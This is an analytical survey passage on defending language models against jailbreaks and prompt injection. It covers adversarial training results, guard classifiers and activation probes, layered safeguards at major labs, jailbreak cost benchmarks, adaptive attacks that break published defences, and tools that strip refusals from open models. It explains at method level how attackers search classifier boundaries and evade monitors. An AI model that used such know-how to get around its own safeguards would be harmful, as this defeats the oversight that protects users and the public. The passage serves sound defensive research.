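Hu and colleagues tested DAT on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection, using five attacks: GCG; PAIR; Best-of-N, which sends 1,000 randomly scrambled copies of a request; direct sampling, which repeats the plain request 1,000 times; and Inpainting, which uses 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion model. An attack counted as successful if any response scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

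The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded. The last column shows compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so higher is better.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, none | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
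| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
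| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

For 36% of the requests, at least one attack succeeded against Llama3-8B trained with DAT, compared with 77% for MixAT, the best of the older methods. On Qwen2.5-14B the figures were 18% and 75%. With 100 requests, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Both parts of the method matter. When Hu and colleagues trained on the diffusion prompts without searching around them, Inpainting broke only 23% of the requests, but Best-of-N still broke 88%. Continuous training stopped Best-of-N completely, but Inpainting still broke 88% of them.

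In another experiment on Llama3-8B, Hu and colleagues varied the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour. Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. In the table, inpainting succeeds 32% of the time against the main version of DAT, which complies slightly more. They present this experiment as evidence for their theorem, but the theorem does not include the number of prompts. More samples from the same generator give a better estimate of R_diff but do not bring the generator closer to natural text.

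Hu and colleagues also compared training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour with training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000. At equal compliance, Inpainting succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the effective prompts and on 61% after training on the ineffective ones. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour also worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones. They conclude that the training prompts have to be data-specific. But they chose the effective prompts by testing them on the model they were about to train, so the result is equally consistent with the usual reasoning behind adversarial training, that a model learns most from inputs that currently fool it.

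### How much of the gain is general

DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the Inpainting attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training prompts. The defenses differ little against the other four attacks. Those results imply that on Llama3-8B, the four attacks together broke 8% to 18% of the requests after DAT, 4% to 10% after MixAT, and 13% to 17% after continuous training. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT and MixAT are nearly equal by this measure.

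The test requests came from a different collection than the training requests, so DAT was tested on new prompts. But those prompts came from a source used in its training, and a model trained on one kind of rewriting usually resists more of the same kind. MixAT and the other methods did not have this preparation.

Inpainting is a realistic test, which counts in DAT's favour. Hu and colleagues built attacks against Llama3-8B and tried them on five other models, including two with defences. The diffusion prompts transferred much better than GCG suffixes or scrambled text. They were also more varied than the other attacks, as measured by similarity in meaning. If such prompts succeed on at least 77% of requests against every older defence on Llama3-8B, those defences have a real gap, and DAT closes much of it.

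It is less clear whether DAT closes the gaps that motivated it. Hu and colleagues open their paper with translation and the past tense, but neither is among the five attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) did test DAT on translated requests, in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They report the responses' average StrongREJECT score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. For translated requests to Llama-3-8B, the score was 9.97 without a defence, 4.21 with latent adversarial training and 4.12 with DAT. For requests disguised as computer code, the scores were 22.34, 19.24 and 18.96.

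In these results, DAT helps about as much as an older method against translated prompts, and neither helps much against prompts disguised as code. Chen and colleagues were testing DAT as a rival to their own method and may not have found the best settings for it. Still, a diffusion model that fills in natural prompts would seldom write one disguised as code, so one would expect DAT's training not to cover such prompts.

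The automatic judge adds uncertainty too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.5, the threshold Hu and colleagues used. By the paper's counts, people found 5,205 (78%) harmless, although it swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful responses. False alarms matter most for attacks with many attempts, because one false alarm is enough for the attack to count as a success. When the paper corrected for them on one small model, Best-of-N dropped from the most successful attack to the least. The paper did not examine adversarially trained models, so the size of the error for DAT is unknown, and the absolute figures in the table could be far from the true values.

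DAT also makes models refuse more requests from ordinary users. Llama3-8B complied with 66.0% of the XSTest requests before training and 46.4% afterwards. Continuous training gives the same 46.4%, so the diffusion prompts don't seem to cause the drop. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT and to 54.4% with continuous training. General knowledge scores fell little or not at all. Chen and colleagues found the same side effect with another set of borderline requests, where DAT raised Llama-3-8B's refusals from 9.97% to 27.43%.

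Some of DAT's robustness could therefore come from refusing more requests of all kinds. Hu and colleagues tested this by varying λ and the number of search steps to produce models that complied more or less often. At every level of compliance, DAT resisted the Inpainting attack better than continuous training and MixAT did. DAT still became less robust as it complied more, but when tuned to comply almost as often as the original model, it was about as robust against this attack as the older methods.

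Both models are small by current standards. A larger model can process requests in a wider range of unusual forms, so the argument of Wei and colleagues implies that its training must cover more kinds of input. It may also generalise better from its training examples, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

### Is variety the active ingredient?

If poor coverage causes the gap, varied training attacks should protect better than uniform ones, all else being equal. Chen and colleagues tested this inside the model. Their method adds a set of vectors to the activations in an early layer, chosen so that the shifts they cause in a later layer are large and point in different directions. It does this by maximising the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts. For two shifts of length 1, the norm is 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles, so finding a new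 direction increases it. The search uses no target answer, yet some of the vectors made the model respond in code, in other languages or in a role.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 512 vectors, on the 64 most dissimilar ones, or on a single vector aimed at a fixed harmful answer. The 64 vectors protected the model as well as all 512, and both sets did clearly better than the single vector, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity. The full method also reduced the score for requests disguised as code to 8.32 on Llama-3-8B, less than half of DAT's score, although Chen and colleagues did not design it around that attack.

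*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar comparison with written attacks. In its main version, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning rewrites the harmful requests used in training. A control run used the same model and settings but trained on collected PAIR attacks instead. The control resisted PAIR well but did poorly against attacks that work differently. On average, it reduced the attacks' success by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the main version. The two sets of attacks may differ in quality as well as variety, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

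*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) measured coverage as how fully the activations seen in training span those that real jailbreaks produce. On Llama-3-8B, coverage and robustness rose together with adversarial training. Without it, coverage stayed low and robustness soon stopped improving. The optimistic view predicts this result, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because turning off adversarial training changes other things too.

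The clearest evidence against a simple version of this view comes from monitors, separate models that check for unsafe behaviour. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained monitors on more and less varied safety data and tested them on kinds of failure that were not in the training data. More variety consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. For other kinds of failure, it made no difference or made detection worse. Detecting failures is a different task from resisting attacks, but the result suggests that adding more kinds of examples does not reliably prepare a model for a kind that is still missing.

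## The view that safeguards around the model can make attacks too costly

A model that fails on some inputs can still be hard to misuse if other safeguards catch most of the failures. People who take this view accept that training will leave some weaknesses. They want developers to surround the model with separate classifiers, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, ban repeat offenders and fix weaknesses quickly. They consider a defence good enough when an attack requires more money, time or risk than it is worth to the attacker.

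Vassilev argues for this view alongside his proof that some prompt gets past any finite set of guardrails. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* describes his approach. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, constantly search for new prompts before attackers find them. Developers update the guardrails against each one, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds anyway. His goal is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He concedes that this may be expensive and gives only partial security. His proof doesn't establish whether the goal is achievable, since a prompt that exists might take five minutes or fifty years to find.

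### How guard classifiers work

A guard classifier is a separate model that checks prompts, answers or both and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, are based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses this list to generate many example prompts and answers, and the classifiers learn from these to tell the two kinds apart. If the policy changes, developers can edit the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

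The title of Anthropic's paper includes "thousands of hours of red teaming". The company deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the British and American government institutes for AI security attacked several versions of the classifiers on Opus 4 and 4.1. They found universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic changed the architecture as a result.

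A classifier that checks only the prompt can stop a request before the model processes it, but the attacker controls the prompt completely. If the classifier checks the model's answer instead, disguising the prompt no longer helps unless the attacker has also got the model to encode its answer. A classifier can also read the prompt and answer together.

A safeguard can also read the model's internal activations. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, citing Anthropic's successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++. The simplest version is a linear probe, which computes w·h + b from the activations h at some layer and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The linear classifier in the cat example did the same calculation with pixels. With 4,096 activations, the probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs billions.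 Timm and colleagues think such probes can be harder to bypass than text filters because they depend on the model's internal representation of what it is writing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how one company combines these parts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, the safeguards work like this:

1. **Refusal.** Training has taught the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones.
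2. **Activation classifiers.** In higher-risk uses, these watch the model while it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. It then either blocks the answer or resumes.
3. **Topic filter.** A fast classifier scans every conversation for content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.
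4. **Safety reasoner.** A slower language model, trained on OpenAI's policy, reads whatever the topic filter flags and blocks high-risk answers.
5. **Account review.** Accounts that set off too many alarms go to automated and sometimes human review, and OpenAI may restrict or ban them.

Splitting the scan into a fast and a slow stage saves computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoner uses 100 units of compute per conversation, the topic filter uses 1, and the filter flags 2% of conversations. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per conversation, compared with 100 for running the reasoner on everything. But the reasoner never runs on a conversation that the filter missed.

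### The price that ordinary users pay

False alarms limit how strict a guard classifier can be, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocks are mistakes.

False alarms are worst in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5. It deliberately sets the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. This "safety margin" is larger than on earlier Claude models. It blocks a large fraction of requests that Anthropic does not consider very concerning, such as scanning publicly accessible systems,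 and occasionally blocks ordinary debugging. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. It admits that this causes friction, and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, which makes false alarms less annoying.

Safeguards around the model may also let a developer relax the model's own refusals. In OpenAI's biology tests, Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of severe requests, compared with 95.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it avoided over-refusal on 98.9% of benign requests, up from 91.7%. OpenAI does not say it accepted the first change to get the second, but a developer can make such a trade safely only if it has good monitors behind the model.

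### How the layers add up

Suppose an attack has to get past a model that fails to refuse 10% of attacks and a guard classifier that misses 5% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attempts get through both. By the formula for repeated attempts, the attacker then needs 139 tries for an even chance of at least one success. But if every attack that passes the classifier also passes the model, the model's refusals add no protection. Then 5% of attempts get through, and 14 tries are enough for an even chance. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how much the two layers' failures overlap.

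OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to reduce this overlap. Its own figures suggest that this is hard to achieve between two similar checks. On a set of difficult cybersecurity cases, its monitoring system caught 74.9% by checking the prompt, 79.8% by checking the answer and 80.6% overall. Checking the prompt therefore added less than one percentage point to checking the answer. If "overall" means that at least one check raised an alarm, independent checks would have caught 1 − 0.251 × 0.202, or about 95%. In biology, the figures were 87.7%, 89.7% and 94.8%, while independent checks would have caught 98.7%. Considerable overlap is unsurprising because both checks belong to one system, but multiplying miss rates without testing for overlap will make the combined protection look much better than it is.

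Account bans make failed attempts more expensive, because new accounts cost money. They also leave traces. If a developer closes an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker in the first case needs 28 accounts for 139 tries, and the attacker in the second needs three. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that Anthropic's monitoring uncovered a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Such monitoring often limits harm after an attacker has got past the first layers. The article also gives the experts' objection that companies have an enormous volume of activity to watch and are wary of shutting out legitimate customers. At that volume, even a low rate of false alarms would flag many legitimate customers.

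For cyberattacks, OpenAI expects the required effort to multiply further, because useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. It argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. This is true only if a block has lasting consequences. If a single block ends the attempt, a method that gets past the safeguards on 90% of turns completes a 50-turn task 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% of the time. If the attacker can repeat blocked turns, the task takes about 56 turns instead of 50, which is hardly a deterrent.

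This calculation does not apply to a universal jailbreak, since one method works for every turn and every request. The attacker only has to search once and can reuse the result until somebody fixes the vulnerability, so defenders have to find it first or fix it quickly. OpenAI used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 processor, or about 80 years on a single one, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With all safeguards running, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. After repairs, the model solved none with the same attack. This shows that the repairs stopped that attack, but not how well they work against similar ones.

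Quick repair also depends on outsiders reporting the jailbreaks they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that researchers outside the companies lack effective channels for this. According to the article, the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak that affected only some cyber tasks. Anthropic has since restored the model and opened a programme through which researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks.

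### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI published the first systematic comparison of attack costs across models. For the study, Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document, and others add a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. They can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more, and ran all 1,500 against each model.

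The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each domain. Half were technical requests that are harmful in themselves, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining attacks were tried on 24 requests and then on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests counted as a universal jailbreak.

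| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, compared with one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks that an expert built by hand did far better, with 77% working on Grok and 46% on Gemini. For cyber requests alone, the cost on Grok fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

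The automatic judges probably undercounted the working attacks. In a sample of 600 responses that people also labelled, the judges counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. They did not check whether the answers were technically accurate.

The spread between models is the best evidence so far that developers can make attacks much harder. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, has worked on robustness for ten years and was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Timm and colleagues credit the result to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. But they could only test each system as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of the layers from that of the model's own training.

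When OpenAI attacked Sol without its surrounding safeguards, the model resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. So if Sol is harder to misuse than GPT-5.5, the improvement probably comes from the safeguards. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either model, so the leaderboard can't confirm any improvement.

Progress can also be uneven within one company. Experts had built ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, and none of them worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3.

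### Why other testers still broke GPT-5.6 Sol

However, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing Sol before the July release, often within hours. Some of the jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

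This does not contradict FAR.AI's result of zero. FAR.AI ran a static test, in which it wrote 1,500 attacks in advance, sent them through the ordinary paid interface and never adjusted any in response to the results. AISI's testers adapted their attacks as they went, and they could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, none of which a real attacker sees. OpenAI also had time to fix the reported vulnerabilities before FAR.AI began testing Sol in the week of 13 July.

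The zero successes in 1,000 random draws are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, that upper limit would mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks, though many would be near-copies of one another and there may be none at all. Timm and colleagues exclude adaptive attacks from this version of their standard because running them at scale costs too much, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended targets.

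Breaking Sol would cost someone recombining known tricks more than $14,000, while government experts with inside information needed only a few hours. The difficulty for a skilled attacker without that information lies somewhere in between, but neither test measured it. The trend favours defenders. Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, though every system they tested remained vulnerable.

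### What a jailbreak leaves of the model's abilities

Defenders also used to find reassurance in what researchers call the jailbreak tax, the loss in answer quality when a complicated jailbreak diverts the model from its task. If this loss is large, even a successful attack on a highly capable model yields only mediocre answers.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests. For each combination, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest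 level of reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

Much of the difference comes from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question, and the larger models can decode texts that the smaller ones can't. This fits the finding by Wei and colleagues that GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected by its inability to read an encoding. Performance fell more on tasks that need more reasoning, and in a preliminary test with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Jailbroken models may therefore still perform much worse on long, difficult projects.

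The best attacks, however, seem to avoid reducing the model's performance. Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak when OpenAI switched off the blocking, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack that AISI published in February 2026. It searches automatically for text that, when placed before a request, leads the guard classifier to let the request through. The request itself doesn't change, so the model can ignore the added text and answer normally.

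Against Anthropic's deployed Constitutional Classifiers, this attack avoided a block on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts while reducing the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Among the other attacks, one elaborate cipher got past the classifier on 52% to 92% of the prompts but reduced the model's ability by about a third, and most of the rest hardly ever got past it. These rates somewhat overstate the danger, since an exchange in which the model itself refused would also count as unblocked. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release, and the evidence supports this conclusion.

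### Grading jailbreaks by what they are worth

Counting jailbreaks is not enough to judge whether attacks are worthwhile, because some jailbreaks matter far more than others. The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework of November 2026 tries to quantify these differences for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Capability gain and breadth measure severity, while ease of use and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The four scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

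The capability gain matters most, and it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic adds little, because attackers can already buy that service. One that makes the model about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards scores 3. For ease of discovery, 0 means finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment, and 3 means anyone can look it up. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

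Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had proposed a similar scale in July, and its examples show that a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same output from the same model would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

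The framework rates each jailbreak by the danger it adds. This is a sensible way to decide which vulnerability to fix first, but it can mislead as a measure of overall safety. If a rival model with weak safeguards acquires a dangerous skill, a jailbreak that unlocks the same skill in a well-defended model gets a lower rating, even though the world has become more dangerous. Someone else therefore has to keep track of the total risk.

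### A guard classifier has a decision boundary too

The most obvious objection is that a guard classifier has a learned decision boundary like any other model, and an attacker can search for the places where it is wrong, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking does. On the pessimistic view, adding classifiers gives the attacker a second model to fool without fixing the original problem. Tests of published detectors against adaptive attacks also support this objection.

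But the guard has some advantages over the main model. It does not have to be helpful, so an attacker can't exploit a conflict between helping and refusing. It can read the model's reasoning, which, as Timm and colleagues point out, need not follow the user's instructions about style and format. The developer can change the guard's threshold in an afternoon. And the impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues does not cover a probe on the model's activations, because it assumes a filter that has no access to the model's internals.

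Searching for errors in the classifier's boundary is also easy to notice. An automated attack on a deployed classifier has to send it many queries, and a lot of the early ones will set off alarms. A system that judges each message separately misses this pattern, but one that counts the alarms from each account can detect the probing. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion of the classifier alone, so their result doesn't show how often such a search would survive account monitoring. That rate would be the most useful figure to have, but it is hard to measure without attacking a live service under realistic conditions.

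### Models that run without the layers

Timm and colleagues raise the other main objection, which is that an attacker stopped by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model. A $14,000 price for an attack on Sol protects little if $58 buys the same help from Grok. It protects only against misuse for which the weaker model isn't good enough.

Open-weight models are a harder problem, because whoever downloads one decides which safeguards to run. The user can leave out the guard classifier, nobody monitors the account, and the developer can't repair a copy it no longer controls. Users can also remove the model's own refusals. A New York Times article republished in The Spokesman-Review describes a tool called Heretic that does this with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who heads an AI security company, told the Times that removing refusals had been very complicated a year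 earlier and now takes only a phone.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. AISI found that the cyber abilities of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about equal to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, layered safeguards on a closed model keep a new cyber ability out of general reach for about half a year, giving defenders time to find and fix the flaws the model can exploit.

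After that, protection has to come from somewhere else, such as removing dangerous material from the training data so that there is no dangerous ability for a jailbreak to unlock. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but the protection might not last if someone fine-tunes the model on the missing material.

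## Whether robustness carries over to attacks absent from training

A developer who can't remove a dangerous ability from a model has to rely on how the model handles attacks that nobody has tried yet. Optimists about adversarial training think that a model trained on a broad sample of attacks will also resist new ones. Pessimists expect robustness to extend only to attacks close to the training examples, so every new kind of attack would work until somebody trains against it.

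Training GPT-3.5 Turbo against past-tense rewording showed that robustness carries over to new requests. But R2D2 resisted nearly all GCG suffixes and remained vulnerable to past-tense rewording. Researchers therefore disagree about whether robustness carries over to new kinds of attack, and much of the disagreement concerns how to test this.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks collected before the defence existed and measures how often they work. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs or adjusts attacks for the defence being tested, to see whether any can be made to work.

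Suppose one rewording in 1,000 gets a model to answer a certain harmful request. A fixed list of 50 rewordings has a 95% chance of containing none that works, in which case the model gets a perfect score. An attacker who tries 3,000 rewordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and one who learns from the model's replies may need far fewer.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the difference on 21 tasks in which one language model attacks another. The defender has a job, such as sorting support tickets or assessing a paper, and the attacker controls part of the text the defender reads. Many of the tasks involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. The attacker sees each response and can try up to 15 times, while the defender has no memory of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.6,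 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in 945 contests.

On the first attempt, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By the fifteenth attempt, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising. The abstract by Jain and colleagues in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher figures from an earlier version, 8.3% to 19.0%.

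Repetition alone could explain much of this rise, since a 1% chance of success per attempt grows to 14% over 15 independent attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the tasks. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history succeeded in none of 36. On these tasks, at least, the attackers succeeded because they learned from how the defender responded to earlier attempts.

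When the attacks from 62 successful contests were replayed unchanged, they worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% of trials on the other two models. Attacks proven on one model are therefore little help in judging how robust another model is.

For an adaptive test to stand in for future attackers, the tester should, among other things, know how the defence works, because real attackers can read the same papers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" both for attackers who know the defence and for attackers who refine their attempts by trial and error. A test can include either without the other.

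The tester also has to state the attacker's budget. *AttriGuard* (2026), which evaluates a defence against prompt injection, meets both conditions. Its attacker receives a description of the defence and a summary of what it blocked, and gets 200 evaluations per case. People should also search for attacks, because they find ones that automated searches miss, and somebody has to check by hand that the successes are real.

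### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known study of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. The team attacked 12 existing defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

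| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
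| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Static attacks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They also succeeded on every request against circuit breakers, which had cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B to 3.8% in tests by Zou and colleagues.

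The defence is the same in both tests and only the attacker differs, so the difference between 2% and 96% shows how much the static test missed. Chouldechova and colleagues would call it incoherent to rank two different defences by rates from different attackers, which they liken to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

An automated search given no information about the MELON defence succeeded against it 76% of the time, and one given full information succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping a defence secret from the attacker during testing can therefore make it look noticeably more robust than it is, though in this case the test would still have exposed a serious weakness.

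Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The effort was unequal, since hundreds of people can try more ideas than one search program. But a popular chatbot has far more than 500 users, and the participants had only limited information about the systems they attacked.

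The team checked all the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge can't explain these results. Each test followed the set-up of the defence's original paper, so percentages such as PIGuard's 71% and Meta SecAlign's 96% come from different conditions and are a poor guide to which defence is best.

### Fixed attacks and attacks inside the training loop

Three of the 12 defences change the model by training, and all three failed almost completely. Nasr and colleagues explain this with a lesson from image models. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only optimising the attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness. They add that this robustness covers only the kinds of attack used in that optimisation, a limit that matters a great deal for language models.

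Dékány and colleagues found that replacing fresh attacks with a fixed set in MixAT, an adversarial training method, roughly doubled the share of harmful requests that an attacker could get the model to answer. But training on fresh attacks prepares a model mainly for the kinds of attack that the search covers. This limit matters little for images, where the search covers roughly the whole perturbation set. With text, a search over suffixes prepares the model for suffixes, and an attacker can use another kind of prompt.

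The study does not test how far this limits methods that rerun the attack during training, because none of its three trained models used such a method. According to He and colleagues, StruQ and Meta SecAlign rely on injections that are handwritten or built from templates. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers without any attacks. The study did not include R2D2, continuous adversarial training, MixAT or distributional adversarial training, so the 100% and 96% figures are not evidence about them.

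The closest test is Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective to catch adaptive prompt injections. Its developers reported that it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. Their result shows that an inner maximisation is not enough when the attacker can use attacks outside the set it searches. It doesn't establish that training against attacks generated in the loop always fails, because it covers only one detector and a related problem, prompt injection.

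### Which robustness spreads

He and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on this question, also with prompt injection. Prompt injection is a harder test than a jailbreak in one respect, because the user's request is harmless and the model can't simply refuse. It has to ignore the hidden instruction and still finish the user's task.

Two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, collected successful attacks on a small model, which was then trained on each collection. The training used either imitation of good responses or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing the task without obeying the attacker. The trained models were then attacked on 40 new tasks by three methods absent from training. Two of these methods adjust the attack after each attempt, with a budget of about 250 attempts per task.

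The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, including those for a third collection, which came from the attacker that He and colleagues built. The last two columns show the success rate of whichever new attack did best.

| Source of training attacks | Attacks collected | Training tasks broken | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
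| PISmith | 7,132 | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

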